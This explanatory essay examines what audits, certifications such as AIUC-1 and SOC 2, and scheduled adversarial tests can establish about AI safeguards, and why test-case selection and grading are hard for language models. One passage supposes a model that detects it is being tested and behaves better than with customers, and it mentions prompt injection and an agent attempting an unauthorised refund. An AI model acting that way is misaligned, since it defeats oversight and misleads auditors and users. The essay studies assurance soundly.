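# What audits and scheduled tests can establish about AI safeguards

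## What assurance evidence is, and what it assumes about the thing tested

Assurance is justified confidence, usually from an independent party, that a stated claim about a system is true. Auditors have long provided it for company accounts by examining the figures, and the controls that keep them right, and giving an opinion that outsiders can rely on. Companies that build or deploy AI systems now want assurance for their safeguards. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system, such as refusal training, a filter on inputs or outputs, a limit on permissions, or monitoring. Increasingly, companies run automated tests on a schedule, map the results to a named standard (SOC 2, which covers the controls of service companies, or AIUC-1, written for AI agents), and hire an auditor to report on them.

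Auditors developed these methods on controls whose behaviour someone could specify in advance. Many AI safeguards are learned models or protect them. A learned model's behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than written rules, and nobody can specify all of it. Whether the methods also work here depends on what the methods assume about the thing being tested. The auditing standards are a good source for those assumptions because they spell out when a few tests are enough.

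### Claim, criterion, control, evidence

In this hypothetical example, with invented figures, an online retailer runs a customer-service agent, a language model that talks with customers in free text and can search the customer database. The agent must never disclose one customer's data to another. It has 2 million conversations a month, and each quarter the retailer tests it on 5,000 adversarial cases, which are conversations in which a tester tries to extract someone else's data. That is one test for every 1,200 real conversations. The retailer also has an ordinary refund system, in which only managers may approve refunds.

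Suppose the retailer claims that from January to March the agent never gave anyone another customer's data. The vocabulary for auditing such a claim comes from ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial statements. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) reproduces the standard. An audit involves at least three parties: the retailer, which is responsible for the agent; the auditor; and the intended users of the report, perhaps a regulator or a business partner. Criteria are the benchmarks for judging the agent's behaviour, and the claim is the result of measuring that behaviour against them. A misstatement is a gap between the claim and what a proper measurement would have shown. Evidence is the information the auditor uses to reach a conclusion, and the auditor has to weigh both its quantity and its quality. A control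 is a procedure or mechanism that helps to make the claim true, so the retailer's safeguards are its controls.

Under ISAE 3000, criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, where "reliable" means that different practitioners would measure the same thing in reasonably consistent ways. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. "Never disclose another customer's data" is still too vague, because it leaves unclear whether the agent breaches it by confirming that an email address has an account, or by telling a husband when his wife's parcel will arrive. Two auditors could read the same transcripts and count different numbers of disclosures. The retailer cannot solve this by asking for a lower level of confidence, since criteria that are unsuitable for the higher level are also unsuitable for the lower one. It can narrow the claim to an aspect that does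 have suitable criteria, but the auditor's report may then need to make clear that it does not cover the rest.

Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article from the accounting firm KPMG, argues that auditors can start work without a settled standard. They would choose criteria such as fairness, reliability and security, tailor them to the system, and then examine both the control environment (governance, data quality, human oversight) and the system's behaviour. Robert Seamans of New York University, interviewed for Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, asks what definition anyone is testing against. Both positions seem reasonable, but they are in tension, because the more an auditor tailors the criteria to one client, the less reason there is to expect another auditor to measure the same thing. The KPMG article acknowledges this risk and recommends starting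 from recognised frameworks and being open about how auditors select the criteria.

An auditor can offer two levels of confidence, called reasonable and limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states an opinion, such as that the safeguards met the criteria from January to March. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a larger risk, and gives a weaker conclusion, roughly that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. Researchers have proposed a separate scale for frontier AI developers. Limited assurance covers a wide range, which the Malaysian Institute of Accountants text describes as running from just above a "clearly more than inconsequential" gain in confidence to just below reasonable assurance. A reader has to check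 the auditor's summary of procedures to see where in that range an audit falls. Even reasonable assurance is not absolute, because auditors test selectively, internal controls have inherent limits, much of the evidence is persuasive but not conclusive, and every step requires judgement.

### Design and operation

A control can fail in its design or in its operation, and auditors test for the two separately. The distinction is clearest in *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditing an American listed company's controls over financial reporting. Design effectiveness is whether the control would meet its aim if competent people with the right authority operated it as prescribed. The refund rule's design is deficient if it covers card refunds but not store credit, since store credit is just as good as money. Operating effectiveness is whether the control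 works as designed. Even if the refund rule is sound, its operation is deficient if an engineer switched it off for a week in March.

*ISA 330*, the international standard on how auditors respond to the risks they have identified, requires the auditor's tests of operating effectiveness to match the planned reliance on the control. An auditor who wants to rely on it at a single date can test it at that date, but one who wants to rely on it for a whole quarter has to test it across the quarter. The auditor must also look at how consistently the company applied the control. The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily give. The weakest is asking people, which is never enough on its own, followed by watching them work, inspecting documents, and finally re-performing the control, which is the strongest.

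Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor cannot infer that a control works from the absence of errors and has to test the control itself. A quarter with no reported leak may therefore inform the auditor's view of the risk, but it does not show that the safeguard did anything. The standard also lets a financial control count as effective despite some deviations, because internal control aims only at reasonable assurance. The retailer's criterion, however, includes the word "never", so it allows no deviations.

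The distinction between design and operation is also less useful when the control is a learned model. The refund rule has a written design, which an auditor can read and find flaws in before running a single test. A model trained to withhold personal data may have no comparable description beyond a statement of its aim. It is then close to a tautology that the model would prevent disclosures if it worked as described, so the auditor has to rely almost entirely on evidence of operation.

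### How an auditor tests a fixed control

A fixed control is a safeguard that follows written rules, so someone can specify it completely. *ASA 315 Appendix 6* (2021), from Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), describes a typical one, an authorisation control that lets users access only the information their job requires. The refund rule is also a fixed control, and a test of it might go as follows.

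The auditor reads the rule in the system's configuration and confirms that it compares the user's role with a list of roles that may approve refunds. She checks who holds the manager role and who can grant it. Then she logs in as a clerk and tries to approve a refund, which should fail, and as a manager, which should succeed. She may add a few odd cases: a manager who left last month, a refund split in two, a manager approving a refund to himself. Finally, she checks who can change the program and whether the company logs the changes. She might make ten attempts in all, and on that basis she will accept that the rule handled every refund in the quarter correctly.

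An auditor who sees the program refuse one clerk's request can conclude that it would refuse every clerk's, because she knows how it works. The program checks only the role, so every clerk's request follows the same branch whatever the clerk's name, the product or the day of the week. Auditors call this the "inherent consistency of IT processing", and under AUASB's *ASA 330*, the Australian text of ISA 330, it is why an auditor may not need to test an automated control more extensively. Once she has determined that the control works as intended, she mostly has to check that nobody has changed it. The PCAOB calls a similar strategy benchmarking. If the controls over program changes, access and operations are effective, and the auditor verifies that the automated control has not changed since she last tested it, she may conclude that it still works without repeating last year's tests.

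In some shops, a supervisor approves refunds by hand. The 2010 text of the international standard on risk assessment, which Chartered Accountants Ireland reproduces, warns that nobody can assume a person applies a rule the same way each time. People skip steps, make mistakes and override the procedure. To find out how the supervisor behaved, an auditor has to sample the refunds. The sample may lead to a different conclusion from the one that all the refunds would have supported, which PCAOB's *AS 2315* calls sampling risk. A bigger sample reduces that risk, other things being equal.

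It isn't obvious which side of this line a learned model belongs on. The refund test depended on knowing which different inputs the program treats alike. Nobody fully knows this for a learned model, so in this respect testing the model resembles testing the supervisor. An auditor might still class the model as an automated control and test it lightly, because it runs on a computer. It is also consistent in a narrow sense, since the same input should give the same output nearly every time if the retailer freezes the model and switches off the randomness in how it picks words. But that consistency doesn't show how the model treats different inputs.

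### Kinds of AI safeguard

Most safeguards on deployed language models fall into a few types, and only some of them are fixed. In a passage reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the AI developer xAI lists safety training, which teaches the model to recognise and decline harmful requests; system prompts, which are standing instructions the model receives before the user's message; and input and output filters, which are classifiers that check the user's requests or the model's answers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) adds monitors that read the model's internal activations to try to detect an unsafe answer before the model produces it. A company can also limit permissions and monitor use after release. Developers usually combine several of these safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies increasingly deploy safety-trained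 models together with filters and other monitors, but attackers still succeed at a high rate.

These families include both fixed and learned safeguards. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents, between "neural" guardrails, which typically use a language model as a judge, and "symbolic" ones, which enforce explicit rules by deduction, as access control does. A product's name is not enough to tell which kind it is. A filter may be a list of banned strings or a trained classifier, and some guardrails advertised as deterministic still depend on a language model to write or carry out their rules. A system prompt is a written rule, but a learned model has to follow it, so for an auditor it counts as a learned safeguard.

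Learned safeguards are much harder to audit than fixed ones, but they are used because many of the distinctions that matter do not show on the surface of the text. For example, the same command can fetch a password for debugging or for theft. *AgentTrust* (2026) reports an experiment with a hand-written pack of rules for cloud and software-deployment commands, developed on one set of cases and tested on another. The rules raised overall accuracy only from 48% to 56% and brought no gain in the categories that depend on meaning. *AgentTrust* proposes a learning system as the alternative, so the comparison calls for some caution, but the difficulty it describes is familiar. The retailer, for instance, can use a rule to block any reply that contains a card number, but no simple rule catches a reply that lets a caller work out where his former wife now lives.

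A learned safeguard's record depends heavily on the inputs it has received so far, so a single catch rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test material. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a widely available safety classifier from Meta. The classifier caught 85% of a curated set of violations, but only 54% of the malicious instructions planted in the tasks of AgentDojo, a test set for agents. It wrongly blocked about the same share of harmless material both times (9% and 10%), so a stricter setting on the first set does not explain the difference. The classifier had learned categories of harmful content, which only partly match the ways an agent can break a policy. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a classifier trained to keep agents within their assigned jobs, which did well on the agents in its training data but worse on new ones.

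### Six assumptions

The auditor's ten refund attempts could serve as evidence about a whole quarter because six assumptions held, at least approximately. Some of these assumptions also hold less well for ordinary software.

1. Someone can list the cases. For the refund rule the list is short: a few roles, a few odd situations. The agent accepts free text of any length over many turns, so nobody can write out the kinds of conversation it will meet and show that the list is complete. Guidance in the University of York's *Verification of the learned model* calls for evidence on all defined operating scenarios, which leaves the hard part in the word "defined". A large program with many interacting settings also has more combinations than anyone can test.

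2. Like cases give like results. Two requests that mean the same to a person can fall on different sides of a boundary that a model has learned, and where the model picks its words partly at random, so can the same request made twice. Conventional programs have a milder version of this in faults that appear only under unlucky timing.

3. Somebody can tell right outputs from wrong ones. A refund goes through or it doesn't. The agent produces prose, and whether a hint about a neighbour's order amounts to disclosure is a judgement on which two careful graders may differ.

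4. Test conditions resemble use, including hostile use. People who want the data will look for wordings that the testers did not try, and a learned model may leave many such wordings open. Plain software can fail here without any attacker. The PCAOB gives the example of a control designed on the assumption that a file will hold only positive amounts, which stops being effective once credits begin to appear in it, though nobody has touched the control.

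5. The control stays the same unless someone records a change. A supplier may update the model behind the agent without telling the retailer, and even a recorded retraining can shift behaviour in places that nobody meant to alter. Auditors already worry about unrecorded changes in ordinary systems: PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 12* includes unauthorised changes to programs and to master data among the risks of using IT.

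6. The control does not react to being tested. A model may pick up cues that a conversation is a test and behave better there than it does with customers. Programmers can write ordinary software that detects a test environment, but somebody has to put the detection in, and an auditor who reads the code has a chance of finding it. With people, auditors have long taken precautions. Under the AUASB text an auditor may carry out procedures unannounced or at unpredictable times where the risk is high, above all when the risk is fraud.

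## From a clause in a standard to a scheduled test

If the retailer wants a certificate to show its business partners, someone has to turn a clause in a standard into quarterly tests, and an auditor has to interpret the results. AIUC-1 illustrates this process well because it combines an audit of controls with regular tests of how an agent behaves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reported that the company had raised $15 million and was offering insurance against agents' failures.

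In July 2026, AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators. The response reproduces the requirements and controls of that month's release. Excluding two retired entries, it lists 51 requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Six have "third-party testing" in their titles. They cover adversarial robustness, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, customer-defined risks, hallucinations, and tool calls (an agent's use of other software, such as a database search). Most of the other 45 concern safeguards, policies, plans and logs.

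### One requirement, from clause to certificate

Under requirement B001, on adversarial robustness, a company must run a testing programme that will "validate system resilience against adversarial inputs and prompt injection attempts". In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads, hoping the model will follow them instead of its operator's. The controls listed under B001 call for adversarial testing "at least quarterly", though the requirement itself sets no interval. The other five testing requirements have "at least every 3 months" in their main text and require the company to appoint expert third parties, whereas B001 mentions a third party only in its title.

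AIUC-1 divides controls into things a company should do and things it may do. Under B001, the company should draw up a taxonomy of adversarial risks, test at least quarterly, keep secure records of the cases and outcomes, and assign owners and deadlines for fixing what the tests find. The safeguards to be tested, such as the input filter and the limits on data access, come under other requirements. An auditor could therefore confirm that the company did everything listed under B001 without judging whether its safeguards are any good.

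The next step is to turn the taxonomy into a test suite. B001 suggests structured red-teaming (having testers attack the system), jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model past its refusal training) and simulated malicious tool calls. Its example of a taxonomy is the 2023 edition of an attack classification from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST issued a new edition in March 2025, which AIUC lists among its own sources, so a company that used the 2023 edition would be working from an outdated list.

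AIUC runs the technical tests itself. In announcing that it had become the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1, the audit firm Schellman (2026) said that certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real incidents. AIUC's requirements and controls do not state how many cases a suite must contain, how testers should choose them, who or what should grade the answers, or how many cases an agent may fail. Both the retailer's 5,000 cases and 5,000 rewordings of the same attack would count as "thousands". Without further instructions from AIUC, two testers seem unlikely to be as consistent as ISAE 3000 expects.

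The retailer also has to find the requirement that matches its promise to shoppers. In A005, "Prevent cross-customer data exposure", "customer" mostly seems to mean a business client rather than a shopper, because the controls include tenant-specific encryption and telling customers when a company will combine their data with a competitor's. A006 covers personal data in the agent's answers, but it requires safeguards and no outside test. To get a regular outside test of its promise, the retailer could add disclosure to its own list of risks, which would bring it under the requirement on customer-defined risks. It could also rely on the requirement to test whether tool calls reach restricted information, but that test would miss a disclosure of data that the agent was allowed to look up.

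Suppose AIUC's testers run the suite on 14 February against version 3.2 of the agent, and the grader marks 12 of the 5,000 answers as disclosures. The stored result should identify the suite, the version, the date and the 12 failures, with transcripts. The retailer assigns someone to fix the problem, and the testers run the cases again. The text of B001 requires the retailer to follow up failures but sets no maximum number of them. AIUC may well apply a pass mark when it decides whether to certify, but its published controls don't contain one. The controls also leave tamper-evident logs optional.

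Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm accredited for AIUC-1, describes the auditor's part as a review of production code, configuration and logs, alongside AIUC's technical evaluations. BSI, the British standards body, calls its part an "Operational Controls Audit" and says it covers governance, policies and processes. Under this division of labour, AIUC sends the adversarial prompts rather than the auditor, and it issues the certificate after reviewing the assessment materials.

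According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which makes customer-service agents, certification typically takes 4 to 10 weeks and lasts 12 months if technical testing takes place at least every three months. Whether quarterly testing is often enough depends on how quickly the agent and its attackers change. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly retest, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

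### An agent, a management system and an organisation's controls

A company that sells AI agents may hold several certificates and reports at once. Fieldguide (2026), which makes an AI platform for audit and advisory firms, announced an AIUC-1 certification in addition to its ISO/IEC 42001 certification and SOC 2 report, and the three cover different things.

| | What it covers | Who sets the criteria | Who examines | What comes out |
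|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent and its safeguards | AIUC | Auditors accredited by AIUC, plus AIUC's own testers | A certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The management system for an organisation's AI | The standards bodies ISO and IEC | Accredited certification bodies | A certificate |
| SOC 2 | A service company's controls over its systems and data | The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) | An accounting firm | A report with an opinion |

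Under ISO/IEC 42001, a management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation sets objectives for its AI, assesses the risks and corrects what goes wrong. A company could have a sound system and still run an agent that leaks data, if it identified the risk and chose a treatment but misjudged how well the treatment worked. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these systems. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers.

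SOC 2 is older and more general. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls at a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers their operation over a period. An auditor might examine who can reach the customer database, who approves software changes, and how the company responds to incidents. Zeltser points out that SOC 2 doesn't cover risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection. He also says that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have threatened the credibility of SOC reports.

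AIUC-1 is the only one of the three built around testing an agent's behaviour, so it matters which agent is tested. Zeltser objects that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which one to certify, and which tools and data flows to include. AIUC did propose a definition to the FSB that distinguished the agent from the larger system of prompts, tools, permissions and people around it. It also told the FSB that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. If the retailer buys a certified agent and connects it to its own customer database, the retailer's partners can learn little about that connection from the certificate.

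The AICPA now wants to combine two of these, SOC 2 and AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported on 19 October that the AICPA and AIUC had partnered to offer what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. According to the *Journal of Accountancy*, the offering is in a pilot phase and the partners expect a full launch in early 2027. The AICPA is separately revising the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until mid-January.

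A good argument for combining SOC 2 audits with AIUC-1 tests is that the audit examines controls over changes, which helps show whether an earlier test result still applies. A test result for version 3.2 is more useful if an auditor has established that the company was still running version 3.2 in March. But the audit doesn't make up for a weak test. If the test suite was narrow, the combined report gives good evidence only that the agent in use passed a narrow set of tests.

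### AIUC's interest in the result

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical evaluations, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC also accredits the auditors. It gave Sensiba full accreditation after watching it audit Cresta, an AI platform for customer service. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an outside body accredits the auditors, as the American accreditation body ANAB did for Schellman. Vendors pick their own AIUC-1 auditors, and audit firms compete for repeat business.

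Zeltser compares AIUC to credit-rating agencies, which charged the companies they rated, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. By his account, AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. This answers the strongest part of the comparison, since a rating agency generally did not have to pay when a bond it had rated highly defaulted.

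The strength of this reply depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. In insurance, one firm often assesses the risk and sells the policy while another pays most of the claims. If AIUC certifies an agent without insuring it, a failure may damage AIUC's reputation, but AIUC has no claim to pay. It also pays nothing for harms that nobody claims for, as when a shopper never learns that the agent gave out her address. An insurer can accept a risky agent and charge a higher premium, whereas a certificate looks the same for a barely acceptable agent as for an excellent one.

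AIUC discloses its commercial interest to the FSB and warns that concentration in a few assurance providers or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". It could answer much of the objection by publishing how many agents fail, the pass mark, what share of certified agents it insures, and how much of their losses it bears itself. The insurance gives outsiders a reason to expect some strictness, but without those figures they can't tell how much.

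### What a crosswalk carries over

Announcements about AIUC-1 also mention the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the OWASP Top 10 and MITRE ATLAS, which are guidance and reference lists rather than tests an agent can pass. NIST's framework is voluntary guidance that groups an organisation's work on AI risk under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes lists of the most serious weaknesses in agents and in applications built on language models. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. A manager might use NIST's framework to decide who is responsible for the risk of disclosure. A tester would get more from the other two, which list weaknesses to look for and attacks to try.

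A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one standard to those of another. With one, a company that reviews its access rights every quarter shouldn't have to prove it separately under five frameworks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tell auditors to check whether a company has mapped its assessments to named standards, and to look for records of red-teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists.

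But two requirements can cover the same topic without requiring the same thing. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) compares the European Union's AI Act with ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework. Its table pairs the Act's article on transparency with the ISO controls on transparency, which seems right. It also pairs those controls with the article on human oversight, which partly concerns people's ability to override the system. A company could explain its system clearly to users without giving anyone a way to stop it.

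AIUC's submission to the FSB contains another crosswalk, from AIUC-1 to the FSB's proposed practices for banks and other financial institutions. The same entry for adversarial testing, B001.1, appears under performance management, cyber risk and third-party risk. AIUC presents the mapping as illustrative, says its controls cover "portions" of the practices, and lists other evidence beside this entry each time.

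Suppose all 5,000 of the retailer's cases come from one template, in which someone writes in English, claims to be another customer and asks for that customer's address. The agent refuses every time. The retailer records the result under B001, and the crosswalk maps it to the three FSB practices. A colleague also adds it to the OWASP entry on prompt injection and to the "measure" heading of NIST's framework, so the compliance dashboard now has six green cells based on a single template.

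All six cells rest on one narrow test. Performance management also requires knowing how the agent handles ordinary conversations and whether it gets worse over time. For cyber risk, the tests should include instructions hidden in an email or a delivery note that the agent reads. Third-party risk includes what happens when the supplier replaces the model. The retailer's 5,000 refusals provide almost no evidence about any of this. If the grader overlooks a kind of disclosure, that mistake undermines all six cells at once, although they look like separate reasons for confidence.

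The crosswalk would be much less misleading if the retailer stated, for each entry, which part of the requirement the test covers and what remains untested. The retailer could also report that all its green cells are based on the same test.

### Evidence that software can read

Companies often assemble their compliance evidence by hand, in risk registers and slide decks. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues complain that this evidence is six months old by the time an auditor asks for it, and they propose to generate it automatically as the model trains. They use an extension of OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, which NIST developed for cybersecurity. FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use, requires OSCAL. OSCAL files can hold a library of controls, those that apply to a given system, the plan for testing them, the results, and a list of failures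 to fix.

The extension adds 16 properties that a control can carry. The right-hand column below is a hypothetical entry for the retailer's disclosure test.

| What the properties record | Properties | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| The check itself | metric, comparison operator, threshold, severity | Number of disclosures; equal to; 0; high |
| When and how it runs, and on what | lifecycle phase, enforcement mode, evaluation method, evaluation window, target type | Validation; block; automated; periodic; system |
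| Why it exists | links to a risk, a treatment, a policy and an objective | Entries in the retailer's risk register and policies |
| Why the threshold is defensible | risk acceptance criteria, threshold justification, reference to stakeholder consultation | No disclosure acceptable; the promise to customers; minutes of a meeting |

The last group is unusual and valuable because it makes a company write down where its pass mark came from. AIUC's published controls lack this information.

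The system has three layers. In the policy layer, a compliance officer writes the controls into a file that the developers store alongside the model's code. In the evidence layer, seven probes record information while the code runs, including which functions it calls, which software and hardware it uses, and cryptographic hashes of the data and the model's parameters. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file will almost certainly change the hash. The enforcement layer looks up each control's metric in a library of 104 functions, computes it and compares the result with the threshold. If a control fails, the software opens a remediation item and, depending on the enforcement mode, logs the failure, sends a warning or halts the process.

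Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried this on a credit-scoring model trained on a public German dataset of 1,000 applicants. They set five controls. Two used disparate impact, which divides one group's rate of positive outcomes by another's, so that 1 means equal rates. Before training, the data passed the controls on class balance and gender but failed the one on age, with a ratio of 0.286 against a minimum of 0.50. The software recorded the failure and opened a remediation item. In blocking mode, it would have stopped the training. The trained model passed the remaining two controls, with an accuracy of 0.795 and a gap of 0.012 between the genders' rates of positive predictions. The age disparity remained because they corrected only for gender.

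The results table gives a ratio of 0.818 for the gender control, just above the minimum of 0.80. But the article's text reports positive rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, and a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. These may also be the wrong rates to compare. The dataset has 300 bad credit risks and 700 good ones, and both rates are close to 30%, so a "positive" outcome here probably means a bad risk. If so, 64.84% of the women and 72.32% of the men were good risks, and the ratio for the favourable outcome is about 0.90, well above the minimum.

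The same control on the same data therefore gives 0.787, 0.818 or 0.90, depending on which figures one uses. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues checked their output files against NIST's official schema, but that check covers only the files' structure, so any of the three numbers would pass.

The thresholds raise a similar problem. The sample file justifies the 0.80 threshold by citing the four-fifths rule, a 1978 American guideline on hiring, although the system is meant to meet European rules on credit scoring. The article gives no source for the looser 0.50 threshold for age. The property for justifying thresholds at least lets readers see how the 0.80 was chosen and dispute it.

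The second trial used a published model that outlines 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. The controls measured how well its outlines overlapped with reference outlines, along with its sensitivity and specificity, broken down by patients' age and gender. The software produced 37 rows of results, each traceable to its control, but the article reports none of the scores. The trial is therefore evidence that the same tooling works with a very different kind of model, but not of how accurate that model is. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues have not yet tried the approach on language models, and it does not cover monitoring after release. The article discloses that Cilla Ugarte founded the company that develops the software.

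A pipeline like this can establish that a named test ran on a named version at a recorded time and gave a recorded result, which is better evidence than a slide deck. A company could still run a test ten times and keep the best result, unless the pipeline logs every run somewhere the company can't edit. The evidence is also weaker when a company rents its model, as the retailer does. The retailer can't compute a hash of parameters on its supplier's servers, so it can record only the version name the supplier gives it.

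The pipeline can't establish that a test measures what its clause is for. Sometimes the two are close, as in one of AIUC's own examples, where an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The controls limit which tools the agent may call and how much it may spend, and the test consists of attempts to exceed those limits. If ordinary software enforces them, an auditor can check them much as she would check the refund rule. B001, by contrast, is about resilience to adversaries, who can write anything they like to the agent. The two results would look the same in the file, each with a metric, a threshold, a timestamp and a pass. How much the B001 result means depends on how someone chose the 5,000 cases and decided which answers were failures.

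## Choosing and grading test cases without a complete specification

Software testers can't try every possible input, so they use one test to represent many untested cases. This requires some knowledge of how the program works and what it should do. With a learned model, both kinds of knowledge are incomplete. Testers can't know in advance which conversations the retailer's agent will handle the same way, so it is hard to choose 5,000 cases that represent the rest. The retailer's policy also doesn't cover every answer the agent might give, so it is hard to grade the results.

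### How testers limit the number of cases

Suppose the refund system requires a second manager's approval for refunds above £500. It can receive tens of thousands of different amounts, but a tester doesn't need to try them all. She divides them into equivalence classes, which are groups of inputs that the program should handle in the same way. The two classes here are amounts up to £500 and amounts above it. She tries one amount from each class. She also tries £500.00 and £500.01, because programmers often make mistakes at boundaries.

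Programs with many settings need another method, because the settings can interact. Ten settings with four values each have 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. Pairwise testing requires only that every value of each setting appear at least once with every value of each other setting. There are 45 pairs of settings with 16 combinations each, which makes 720 pairs of values to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough. The method works because most faults in ordinary software depend on one setting or on two together, but it can miss a fault that needs three particular values.

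Testers also measure code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests have run. If no test has run the branch for refunds above £500, the tester knows to add one. Full coverage doesn't prove that the program is right. If the programmers forgot about store credit, the program has no code for it, and the tests can run every line without revealing the omission.

### Why these methods work badly on prompts

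A language model processes text as tokens, which are words and fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. The number of possible inputs does not by itself make a system hard to test. A program that checks whether the word "refund" appears in a 100-token prompt has just as many, but a tester who can read the program needs only a handful of tests, because she knows that the prompts fall into two classes and which prompts belong in each. A language model is harder to test because no known rule sorts prompts into classes that the model treats alike.

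One test may not be enough to cover all requests with the same meaning. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives evidence of this from more than 500 benchmark runs on 14 models. Agents often coped well with technical failures such as a timeout, but rewording a request without changing its meaning could make them fail or take a different action. Even repeating the same task under identical conditions frequently produced different outcomes. The models date from early 2024 to late 2025, so current ones may do better, but over that period reliability improved only marginally while accuracy rose steadily.

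Testers can at least measure how badly the assumption fails. They can reword each request several ways, run each version several times (the Princeton researchers used five runs per task), and count how often the outcome changes. They don't need to know the right answer, because if the agent refuses one wording and complies with another that means the same, at least one outcome is wrong. A low count is evidence that like cases give like results for the kinds of rewording tested, but not for other kinds.

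Code coverage is almost useless here because a neural network runs nearly the same code for every prompt, mostly multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers. The differences in behaviour come from the parameters. ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), the published part of a new series of standards on AI testing, therefore places techniques based on code structure at the level of modules beneath the model, where they can show that the software around the model works.

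*DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) proposed an equivalent for neural networks called neuron coverage, the share of a network's artificial neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. The researchers hoped that inactive neurons, like unexecuted code, would show testers where faults might be. But one neuron can take part in many behaviours, and the same neurons can be active whether the network is right or wrong. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) found that generating test inputs to increase coverage produced tests that detected fewer defects and looked less natural.

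Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2019) proposed surprise adequacy, which compares a network's activations on a test input with its activations on the training data. Inputs that produce unusual activations may deserve a tester's attention first. This helps when human labelling is expensive, but it doesn't show when testing is sufficient, and no measure has become an accepted replacement for code coverage. People who test language models mostly choose test cases by category instead.

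### Categories of harm and attack

A taxonomy of harms lists outputs a system should not produce, and a taxonomy of attacks lists ways to elicit them. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* (2026) describes how the January version of AIUC-1 uses a taxonomy of harms. Requirement C001 calls for a taxonomy of harmful, out-of-scope, hallucinated and other high-risk outputs, based on the company's own application. Under C002, the company must test internally across all its defined categories before deploying any change that needs formal approval. The quarterly outside tests cover particular harms, including high-risk advice, offensive content, bias and deception.

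This is much better than having no list, because it would stop the retailer from drawing all 5,000 cases from one template and would give the auditor something definite to check. But the retailer writes the list, and can make full coverage easier by including fewer categories.

Even with a good taxonomy, testing every category does not show how the model behaves throughout each one. Unlike an equivalence class, a category of harm groups inputs by how people sort harms, not by how the program treats them. Suppose the retailer's taxonomy has an "impersonation" category that includes a man who claims to be the customer, a woman who claims to be the customer's solicitor, someone who asks in Welsh, and someone who collects an address in fragments over eight turns. A person can see that these are all versions of one trick, but the model may process them differently, so its refusal of the first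 is weak evidence that it would refuse the last.

The retailer could use pairwise testing to build a more varied suite. It might describe each conversation by ten attributes, such as the language, the claimed identity, the data sought and the number of turns, with four possible values each. If 30 combinations covered every pair of values, 5,000 cases would allow about 165 wordings of each combination. That seems a sensible way to allocate the cases, but the suite would still cover only the attributes that someone thought of. It would also establish less than it does for ordinary software, where one run of each combination is enough, because an agent that passes every tested wording may still fail on another.

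Standards bodies have mostly kept the conventional vocabulary of software testing. Under the ISO/IEC overview, a company lists the risks of its AI system, rates their likelihood and consequences, and chooses tests to address them, such as equivalence partitioning with a measure of how many partitions the tests cover. The overview adds two levels of testing that ordinary software lacks, one for the data that go into the model and one for the model itself. It also calls it essential to repeat the initial model tests periodically. This approach is reasonable, but partitioning prompts is useful only to the extent that testers have reason to believe the model handles the prompts in each partition alike.

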